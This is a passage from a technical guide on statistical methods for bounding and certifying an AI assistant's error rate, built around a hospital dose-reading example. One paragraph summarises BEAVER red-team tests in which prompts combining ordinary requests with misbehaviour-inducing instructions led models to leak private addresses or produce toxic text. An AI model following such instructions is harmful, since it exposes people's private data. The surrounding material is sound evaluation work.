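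Bringing that joint bound down to 1% would require the assistant to read 666 letters without a mistake at every hospital, or 26,640 in all. The number per hospital is far lower than the 36,889 that Hoeffding's inequality required for a margin of one percentage point, but an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% has less than a 4% chance of reading 666 letters without a mistake. A 1% bound at each hospital is therefore realistic only if the assistant's error rate is far below 1%, or if the hospitals' letters overlap enough (a small χ²-radius) for them to share one sample.

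### Fixed questions and the questions they stand for

A model's accuracy on the questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) needs a different margin of error from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent (generalized accuracy). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) sets out the statistics of both. Many evaluators calculate either margin by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. This gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for chance in which questions were chosen. The test's questions are fixed, so benchmark accuracy varies only with how the model happens to answer on a given run.

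The report recommends considering *generalised linear mixed models*, which other sciences use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is

log(chance of right answer / chance of wrong answer) = model's ability − question's difficulty

where the difficulties in the wider population follow a bell curve. Fitting the formula to many models at once lets the results for all of them help to estimate each question's difficulty.

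NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy in the wider population, but the simple average had the widest margins. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

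The mixed model also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were the hardest for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. A tester who relies on pharmacists to say which letters are difficult could likewise misjudge which ones are difficult for a model.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, which can be partly checked using the fitted model. These assumptions need particular care when the limit is 1%, because an accurate assistant fails mostly on the few hardest letters. The bound therefore depends on the hard end of the difficulty curve, where the test has the fewest letters. If weekly medicines form a separate cluster of hard letters, a bell curve will fit that end badly. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires no assumptions about difficulty, so it is the safer choice for the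 company's main claim.

### Reading the same letter several times

Rerunning the assistant on a letter that pharmacists have already read costs very little, so the company might have it read each of the 6,000 letters five times. The company can't count these readings as 30,000 letters, because the five readings of each letter are a group of related items and the design effect applies to them too.

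In the earlier example, the assistant always misreads 40 letters out of 10,000 and misreads another 120 half the time. The correlation between two readings of the same letter is about 0.70, so the design effect for five readings is 1 + 4 × 0.70, or 3.8. Reading 6,000 letters five times each, for 30,000 readings, therefore gives about as much information as reading 7,900 letters once each. That is a useful gain for no extra work by the pharmacists, but even unlimited readings of the same letters would be equivalent to only about 8,600 letters read once.

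How much it helps to repeat questions depends on the task. NIST's models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other asking whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered more consistently when a question was repeated, and their performance varied more from one question to the next. Repeating those questions therefore adds little, and a tester would do better to write new ones. Repeating the questions about arguments adds more.

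Repeated runs also help separate permanent failures from intermittent ones, which a single accuracy score can't do. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to NIST's draft advice on benchmarks, argues that a single run should never count as establishing reliable capability.

Their evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

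For each task, the researchers worked out the share of attempts that succeeded, p̂, and scored the model's *outcome consistency* as

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The average score across tasks was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice wherever the model allowed it. The remaining randomness came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests the servers were handling.

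Accuracy had risen a lot over the two years, but an overall reliability score had risen only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score combines consistency, robustness and predictability, which is how well a model's confidence matches its results. Most models were robust to tool failures and changes in data format, but many were still sensitive to a reworded request. Newer models' confidence levels were more accurate on average, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

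Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more. The formula may also contribute, because it gives the top score to a model that fails a task every time, and weaker models do that more often. The scores are also rough with only five attempts per task. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2, not zero.

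Rabanser and colleagues present their study as a starting point because it covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools in each. The study's τ-bench results also show how little repeated runs can tighten an error bound. A model that succeeded in all 130 attempts would have passed only 26 different tasks. If a task counts as failed when any of its five attempts fails, the upper bound on that model's failure rate in similar tasks would be 10.9%.

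### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Some researchers avoid the question of whether a test set is representative by defining the population themselves. They write a program that generates random prompts, test the model on a sample of them and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the results. Because the program draws each prompt independently from a known distribution, the bound is valid for that distribution.

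Lumos is a programming language for writing such programs. The tester lists the elements of a situation, such as a car, a barrier and the weather, and sets the chance of each. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the language to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes. The table shows 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, each based on 200 scenes.

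| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

All these intervals are valid, but a buyer who wants a single accuracy figure for right turns has to assume how often it rains. Qwen2-VL answered 83.2% of the right-turn questions correctly in clear weather and 6.0% in rain. If a tenth of journeys are in heavy rain, its overall accuracy is about 75%, and if half are, it is about 45%. The score also depends on the choice of question. A right turn was possible in every scene, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% without using the image.

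The tester also has to decide which of a model's possible responses to a prompt count. Nazeri and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a single fixed prompt. In one experiment, the model Phi-4 gave no harmful responses, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that probability was 26.4%, which corresponds to 12 responses with none harmful. They then searched the tree of possible responses, following the branches most likely to turn harmful, and added up the probabilities of the harmful responses they found. This proved that the probability was at least 2 in 100 trillion at the model's usual degree of randomness. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, so the search established that harmful responses were possible but not whether they were common enough to matter.

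BEAVER narrows the range from both sides. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, start with the model's most likely next words and keep extending the most probable unfinished response. Whenever a response is complete, an automatic checker decides whether it breaks a rule, such as revealing a private email address. At any point,

lower bound = total probability of the acceptable responses found so far

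upper bound = 1 − total probability of the unacceptable responses found so far

These two bounds have no sampling error, so the true chance of an acceptable response must lie between them. The gap is the total probability of the unexplored responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks to extend their results from one prompt to many. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They counted a prompt as risky if BEAVER proved that the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule, then used the Clopper–Pearson formula to turn the count into a lower bound on the share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts were risky for each of the five models tested. On the toxic language task, the lower bound was 83% or higher for three models, but only 14% and 26% for the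 other two.

These are lower bounds on risk, because a prompt that BEAVER couldn't settle counted as not risky. They show that a model is unsafe on many of the prompts, but a low figure wouldn't show that it is safe. BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide, and the researchers capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible responses grows quickly with length.

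Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two tools and found that the result depends heavily on which responses are counted. Across ten sets of privacy prompts, BEAVER bounded the average chance that Qwen3-4B would leak an address between 24% and 48%. When the researchers took one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 1% to 6%. The first interval is higher because it includes unlikely responses that the default settings would rarely or never produce. It is the relevant one for someone worried about attackers who can change the settings, while a company that controls the settings would want the second.

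For the dose reader, a program could generate letters with any mix of layouts and medicines, and the company could easily calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound for that mix. The bound would apply only to the program's letters. To apply it to the hospitals' letters, the company would have to show that the program produces each kind of letter as often as the hospitals do, which would require a random sample of real letters anyway.

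### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A billion requests to a model will include many situations that a test of 1,000 doesn't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the small test to predict failures at that scale before any occur.

A request can be risky even if the model happened to answer it well, so they estimate each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour in a single response. They then measure how fast the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −log(−log *p*) for the riskiest request in *n* rises linearly with log *n*. They fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

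For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Here, a tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%. The forecast is sensitive to the starting values. If the probability for 1,000 requests were 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 1.1%.

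Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some forecasts must have missed by far more, because the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look ready for release when it isn't.

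They also forecast how common high-risk requests would be when none had appeared in the test. The new method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of 2,000 or more.

Two assumptions limit what a certifier can do with these forecasts. First, the test requests have to come from the same distribution as the requests in use. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when it fails. Second, the straight line has to continue beyond the data. It held well enough up to the sizes they could check, but nobody has confirmed it for billions of requests. Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts are estimates with no guarantee of accuracy, and a certificate shouldn't present one as an error bound. The forecasts are better suited to deciding which behaviours need more tests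 before release.

The method suits failures that happen occasionally on many inputs. Suppose the dose reader always misreads letters in one hospital's new layout and reads everything else perfectly. If the sample includes none of those letters, every elicitation probability is zero, so the method has no line to extend.

### The cost of choosing the best score

All these bounds assume that the company tests one assistant. If it tests several and certifies the one with the fewest errors, it will tend to choose one that was lucky. The same thing happens on public leaderboards, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much luck contributes to the top score.

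To estimate how much the leading model's score owes to its being selected as the best, they repeat the selection on smaller sets of tasks. From a benchmark with *N* tasks, they draw a smaller random sample of *m* tasks, allowing repeats, and rank the models on it. They record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. To get the estimate, they average this excess over thousands of samples and multiply it by √(m/N), because luck affects scores less when there are more tasks.

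The data for SWE-bench Verified covered 173 entries and 500 tasks. The two joint leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction. Thirteen entries had scores too close for the 500 tasks to separate reliably. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on sets of only 50 tasks.

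To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Related tasks could be a problem, since the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. Drawing whole projects instead of single tasks barely changed the correction there, although other benchmarks were more sensitive. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it doesn't remove the effect of memorised solutions, which OpenAI had found on SWE-bench Verified.

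This kind of selection can make an error bound very unreliable. Suppose the company has ten versions of the assistant, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on a separate sample of 299 letters. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean result, but the chance of at least one clean result among the ten is 40%. If the company then reports only that version, the "95% confidence" it claims is far too high. It could allow for the choice by dividing the 5% among the ten versions, which would require 528 clean letters instead of 299. Or it could choose the version using one set of letters and certify it on a fresh set, in which case 299 clean letters are enough.

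## Assembling the suite and wording the certificate

Suppose the company can pay pharmacists to check 10,000 letters, which it has to divide among a broad sample, targeted probes and a search for failures. Software engineers faced a similar choice long before language models existed. Most preferred tests designed around a program's structure and regarded random testing as the worst option.

### Random and directed tests in software

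Duran and Ntafos challenged that preference with simulations in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). They divided a program's possible inputs into classes, as a tester might by grouping inputs that follow the same path through the code. For directed testing, they took one input from each class. For random testing, they took the same total number from the whole range.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a case with inputs divided into 25 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of having more than 98% of its inputs fail. In the other classes, fewer than 4.9% failed. On average, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 directed tests. Since choosing random inputs requires no analysis of the program, Duran and Ntafos suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

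Hamlet and Taylor found this so surprising that they varied the number of classes, the number of tests and the failure rates. Across these variations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as directed testing. This fell to as little as 77% when users rarely reached the bad classes. They concluded that directed tests have a clear advantage only when the tester already suspects where the failures are and can confine the tests to that area.

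They therefore proposed *suspicion testing*, which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, changed late or made a designer uneasy. For the dose reader, this might mean testing medicines that earlier versions misread, or letters affected by a recent prompt change.

Directed tests that find no failures are weak evidence of reliability. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, the tester can be confident only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

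### What remains after repair

Finding a failure improves a program only if somebody fixes it, and some fixes matter far more than others. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) therefore compared testing methods by how often the program would fail in use after testers had fixed every failure they found.

They divide a program's failures into *failure regions*, each a set of inputs that a single repair would fix. Let qᵢ be the chance that an ordinary input falls in region *i*, and dᵢ the chance that a directed test does. After *T* directed tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate is

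Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

because a region still causes failures only if all *T* tests missed it. For random tests, dᵢ is equal to qᵢ.

If there is only one region, directed testing is better when d is greater than q. But if writing and checking one probe letter takes as long as checking five random letters, the probe has to be about five times as likely as a random letter to reveal the failure.

When a program has several failure regions, one testing method can find more failures than another and still be less likely to make the program good enough. In one example, a large region causes failures on 1% of inputs and five small ones cause failures on 0.1% each. The testers have six tests and want to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, so they must find either the large region or all five small ones.

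The directed testers run one test in each of six areas, with a 50% chance of finding each small region but only a 1% chance of finding the large one. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for random testing, but reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for random testing. Their average remaining failure rate is slightly lower (1.24% against 1.44%), so the better method depends on whether the testers care about the average or the target.

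Frankl and colleagues call an extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use.

The number of tests can also change which method is better. In another example, one region causes failures on 0.1% of inputs and 19 others cause failures on 0.01% each. Directed tests are good at finding the large region but very poor at finding the small ones.

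| Number of tests | Failure rate after random tests | Failure rate after directed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| 1,318 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.19% |

The directed tests soon find the large region but then achieve almost nothing, while random tests go on finding the small ones.

These calculations assume that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes a whole region without causing new failures. The second assumption is doubtful for a neural network. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that a single wrong answer does little to help developers debug a network. Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another, as it did with BERT on HANS.

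Frankl and colleagues also count failures only by frequency, not by harm. Mistaking weekly methotrexate for daily can kill a patient, so the company should test for that error even if it is very rare. Random tests would probably miss it, but a directed test might find it. However, directed tests can't show how reliable the repaired program is.

### Scenario tests for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars can let a car drive ordinary routes and count its failures, but showing that serious failures are rare enough may take millions or billions of miles. Many prefer to stage dangerous scenarios, often in a simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the software results to this choice, treating ordinary driving as random testing and staged scenarios as directed testing.

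Suppose there are ten types of scenario, and the car fails 5% of the time in one type and never in the others. The developers run 100 tests. In staged testing, they run ten tests of each type, while in ordinary driving each type comes up as often as it occurs on the road.

| Share of driving that is the risky type | Chance that ordinary driving finds the failure | Chance that staged tests find it |
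|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 87% | 40% |

Staged tests do better than ordinary driving when the risky type is much rarer than one in ten, and worse when it is much more common. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults like these would make a car only slightly safer.

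A simulator adds another source of error. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the true rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, and the simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%. An improved simulator with 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) just passes.

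The company could compare error rates on invented and real letters in the same way, but the check works poorly when errors are rare. A small sample of real letters will often produce no errors, so invented letters that are too easy could pass the check. Even if the rates match, the two sets may produce different errors.

### Deciding when to stop searching

A search for failures could go on forever, so the company needs a rule for stopping. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) takes one from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest can't count the species nobody has caught, but if many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

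The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number. If *n* tests have revealed f₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, then

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose each test has a chance *p* of revealing a particular kind of failure. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in *n* tests is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the first *n* − 1 tests miss it and the *n*th reveals it. Adding this up over every kind gives the chance that the *n*th test reveals a new kind of failure.

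Suppose pharmacists write letters to make the assistant fail. After 400 letters they have found 13 kinds of error, six of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next letter reveals a new kind is 6/400, or 1.5%. After 800 letters they have found 17 kinds, two of them only once, and the estimate is 0.25%. If the company decided beforehand to stop once the estimate fell below 0.5%, it can stop. The number of letters has to include those the assistant read correctly.

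The estimate assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same source, but people and programs usually adapt their search to what they have found. Böhme tested the method on AFL, a program that builds new inputs from earlier ones that proved useful. AFL ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more tests. This does not show that they would be equally accurate for a group of pharmacists.

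The 0.25% is also the chance that this search will find a new kind of error, not the chance that a hospital letter will contain one. Different pharmacists might find new kinds immediately. The estimate also depends on how errors are grouped, because splitting them into narrower kinds produces more that appear only once. If f₁ is zero, the estimate is zero, but undiscovered failures may still exist.

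### A plan for 10,000 letters

The software results favour using most of the letters for the broad sample, because that sample supports the claim and finds common errors, including those nobody suspected. The rest can be used to check specific suspicions and to run a final test.

| Order | Part | Letters | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probes of three hypotheses | 2,000 | Whether a named feature changes the answer |
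| 2 | Adversarial search | 1,000 | That certain failures can happen |
| 3 | Broad sample | 6,000 | An error bound for the version tested |
| 4 | Sealed letters | 1,000 | An error bound for the version on sale |

Before any testing, the company writes down its claim and its rules for passing. Each hospital then draws 175 letters at random, randomly assigns 150 of them to the broad sample, and keeps the other 25 sealed on its own computers. If the hospitals write different numbers of letters, they should draw the sealed letters in proportion to their output, so that a few heavily weighted letters don't loosen the bound.

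**Probes.** The 2,000 letters form 1,000 pairs. Pharmacists edit real letters from outside the two random samples so that the letters in each pair differ in only one feature.

- *The assistant reports the first amount it sees.* In 400 pairs, the tablet strength comes after the dose in one letter and before it in the other.
- *The assistant reads weekly doses as daily.* In 300 pairs, only the schedule changes.
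- *The assistant reports medicines that the doctor has stopped.* In 300 pairs, "continue" becomes "stop".

The developers see only half of the pairs for each hypothesis. The other half use different wordings and layouts, and the company withholds them until repairs are complete. If the assistant gets both letters right in all 200 withheld pairs for the first hypothesis, the share of such pairs it would get wrong is at most 1.5%, at 95% confidence. For the other hypotheses, with 150 withheld pairs each, the same perfect result gives a bound of 2.0%.

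Pharmacists search for failures using up to 800 letters, following the stopping rule. After the repairs, they write about a dozen new letters for each kind of error they found, to check that the repair works on more than the original examples.

**Broad sample.** The company repairs the faults that the probes and search revealed, freezes the result as version 2 and runs it on the 6,000 letters. Suppose it gets 30 wrong, which gives the 0.68% bound calculated earlier.

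Choosing letters more carefully might make the sample more informative. Li, Cao and colleagues used a network's internal representation of each input to choose a representative subset, and needed only about half as many labelled items as random sampling for the same precision. They tested this on image classifiers, so the company would need to try it on letters first. A simpler method, which grouped inputs by the network's confidence, worked much less well when the network didn't suit the new data.

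### Why repairs spoil the test

Version 2 already meets the 1% limit, so the company could certify it. But suppose 18 of the 30 errors involve medicines the doctor had stopped, described in wording the probes didn't cover. Fixing this could more than halve the error rate, so the company produces version 3.

Version 3 may now read all 6,000 letters correctly. That wouldn't justify a new bound of 0.05%, because the developers changed the assistant until it got those particular letters right. It would pass them whether it had learnt the general rule or only the 30 answers. Hamlet and Taylor make the same point about ordinary software, where passing a test is no longer evidence of reliability once programmers have corrected the faults it was designed to find. The old letters are still useful for checking that a repair hasn't broken something, since failing on them still shows that the assistant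 has a fault.

The sealed letters had no influence on the repair, so they can give a valid error bound for version 3. With 1,000 letters, the bound stays below 1% if version 3 makes at most four errors.

| True error rate of version 3 | Chance of passing the sealed test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 44% |
| 1.0% | 3% |

The sealed test can therefore confirm a large improvement, but it would fail version 3 more than half the time if its error rate were still 0.5%. A company that expects to make repairs after the broad sample should seal more letters. With 3,000 sealed letters, an assistant with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 92% of the time.

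The company can also use what it knows about version 2. Version 3's error rate can't exceed version 2's plus the share of letters that only version 3 misreads. To measure that share, the company runs both versions on 20,000 new random letters. Pharmacists check only the letters on which the versions disagree, because the repair can't have created an error where both give the same answer.

Suppose they find eight new errors. At 97.5% confidence for each part, the bounds are 0.71% for version 2 and 0.08% for the new errors. Adding these gives a bound of 0.79% for version 3, at 95% confidence. This takes much more computing, but if the repair changed few answers, the pharmacists probably need to check only a few hundred more letters.

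The company can use the sealed letters only once. If version 3 fails and the developers study its errors, those letters are as spoilt as the 6,000. The company can still sell version 2, since the repair didn't affect the evidence for it.

### When the results conflict

A failed probe and a good average can both be accurate. Suppose the assistant reads only 61% of tablets-first letters correctly but gets just 0.5% of the broad sample wrong. The company should first count how often hospitals use that order. If they used it in 2% of letters, those letters alone should produce about 47 errors in the sample of 6,000. Pharmacists found only 30 errors in total, so either the order is probably rarer than that or the edited letters are harder than real ones.

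If the order is rare, the average claim still holds, but the company should repair the fault or state it in the certificate. It should also check how often the order occurs at each hospital, because a hospital whose template puts tablets first in half its letters could have an error rate of nearly 20%. If the error could kill a patient, the company shouldn't issue the certificate until it has repaired the fault, even if the average is excellent.

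If the model passes the probes but its average score on the broad sample is poor, the company has no grounds for a certificate. Something other than the three suspected faults is causing the errors. Pharmacists should sort the errors from the broad sample by type and write new probes for the most common types. They should also rule out cut-off answers and their own mistakes as causes.

The adversarial search may find a failure of unknown frequency. Suppose the assistant misreads a dose when a page break separates the number from its unit. A program can search the hospitals' archives for such breaks without anybody reading the letters. If it finds none in 30,000 random letters, we can be 95% confident that they occur in at most 0.01% of letters, which is too rare to breach the 1% limit.

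Some failures have no feature that a program can search for. The broad sample still puts an upper limit on how common they can be in the version tested, provided pharmacists would recognise them as errors. If none of the 6,000 letters produced a given kind of failure, it affects at most 0.05% of letters. Many rare kinds can add up, so the company can't treat every failure it finds as negligible on this basis, but the overall error bound already includes them all.

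### The certificate

Suppose version 3 gets two of the 1,000 sealed letters wrong and passes all the withheld probes. The certificate below follows the earlier checklist for the claim.

- *Claim.* Version 3 of the assistant reports a wrong dose in at most 1% of discharge letters from the 40 hospitals named in the annex, taken together. Our confidence in this limit is 95%. The limit does not apply to each hospital separately.
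- *Evidence.* After the last repair, version 3 read 1,000 randomly chosen letters that its developers had never seen. It reported a wrong dose in two. The highest error rate compatible with this result is 0.63%.
- *Population.* The certificate covers typed letters in English that these hospitals complete between 1 January and 31 December 2027. It does not cover handwritten letters.
- *What counts as an error.* A letter is wrong if any medicine is missing or has the wrong amount, unit or frequency. The assistant read each letter once. Two pharmacists read it independently, and a third settled any disagreement.
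- *Assumptions.* Letters in 2027 will be similar to those in the test, with a similar mix of medicines and layouts. The pharmacists' agreed answers are correct. Hospitals will use the prompt, settings, stock lists and output limit in the annex.
- *What we looked for and did not find.* Putting the tablet strength before the dose caused no errors in 200 pairs of letters. We found no confusion of weekly and daily doses in 150 pairs, and no reporting of stopped medicines in another 150. These faults could still affect up to 1.5% of letters like those in the first set and 2.0% of letters like those in the other two.
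- *Known failures.* Our search found 17 kinds of error in version 1. Version 3 still makes one of them, when a page break separates a number from its unit. We found no such break in 30,000 letters from the hospitals' archives. Other failures may exist that we did not find.
- *What ends this certificate.* It ends if the company changes the model, prompt, settings or provider. It stops covering a hospital that introduces a new letter template, record system or type of clinic, until pharmacists have tested the new letters. It also ends if pharmacists find four or more wrong letters in a monthly check of 100 chosen at random.

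If the true error rate were exactly 1%, four or more errors would turn up in fewer than 2% of monthly checks. If the rate rose to 5%, that many would turn up in about 74% of them. The monthly check is therefore good at detecting a large increase in the error rate, but it can't show that the rate is still below 1%.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST has published two drafts that address some of the same topics. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces AI 800-2, voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models. The guidance divides evaluation into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

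The certificate covers each heading. Its claim and population define the objective, the annex records how the company ran the assistant, and the error bound and known failures belong in the report of results. However, AI 800-2 deals only with automated benchmarks, which NIST says can't meet every evaluation objective. The company's plan also needs pharmacists to check letters and search for failures. NAAIMES (2026), the international guidance used for the claim checklist, also excludes red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the interpretation of results.

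NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a broader approach. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and follows four stages to build a customised assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The company could treat the probes, search and broad sample as separate Events that measure, among other things, the error rate and the effect of word order.

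The framework also aims to assess an AI system's real-world impact, which the certificate doesn't cover. The assistant's effect on patients depends on whether staff notice its wrong doses and act on its correct ones. To measure that effect, the hospitals would need another Event in which staff use the assistant in their normal work and researchers record which errors the staff catch.
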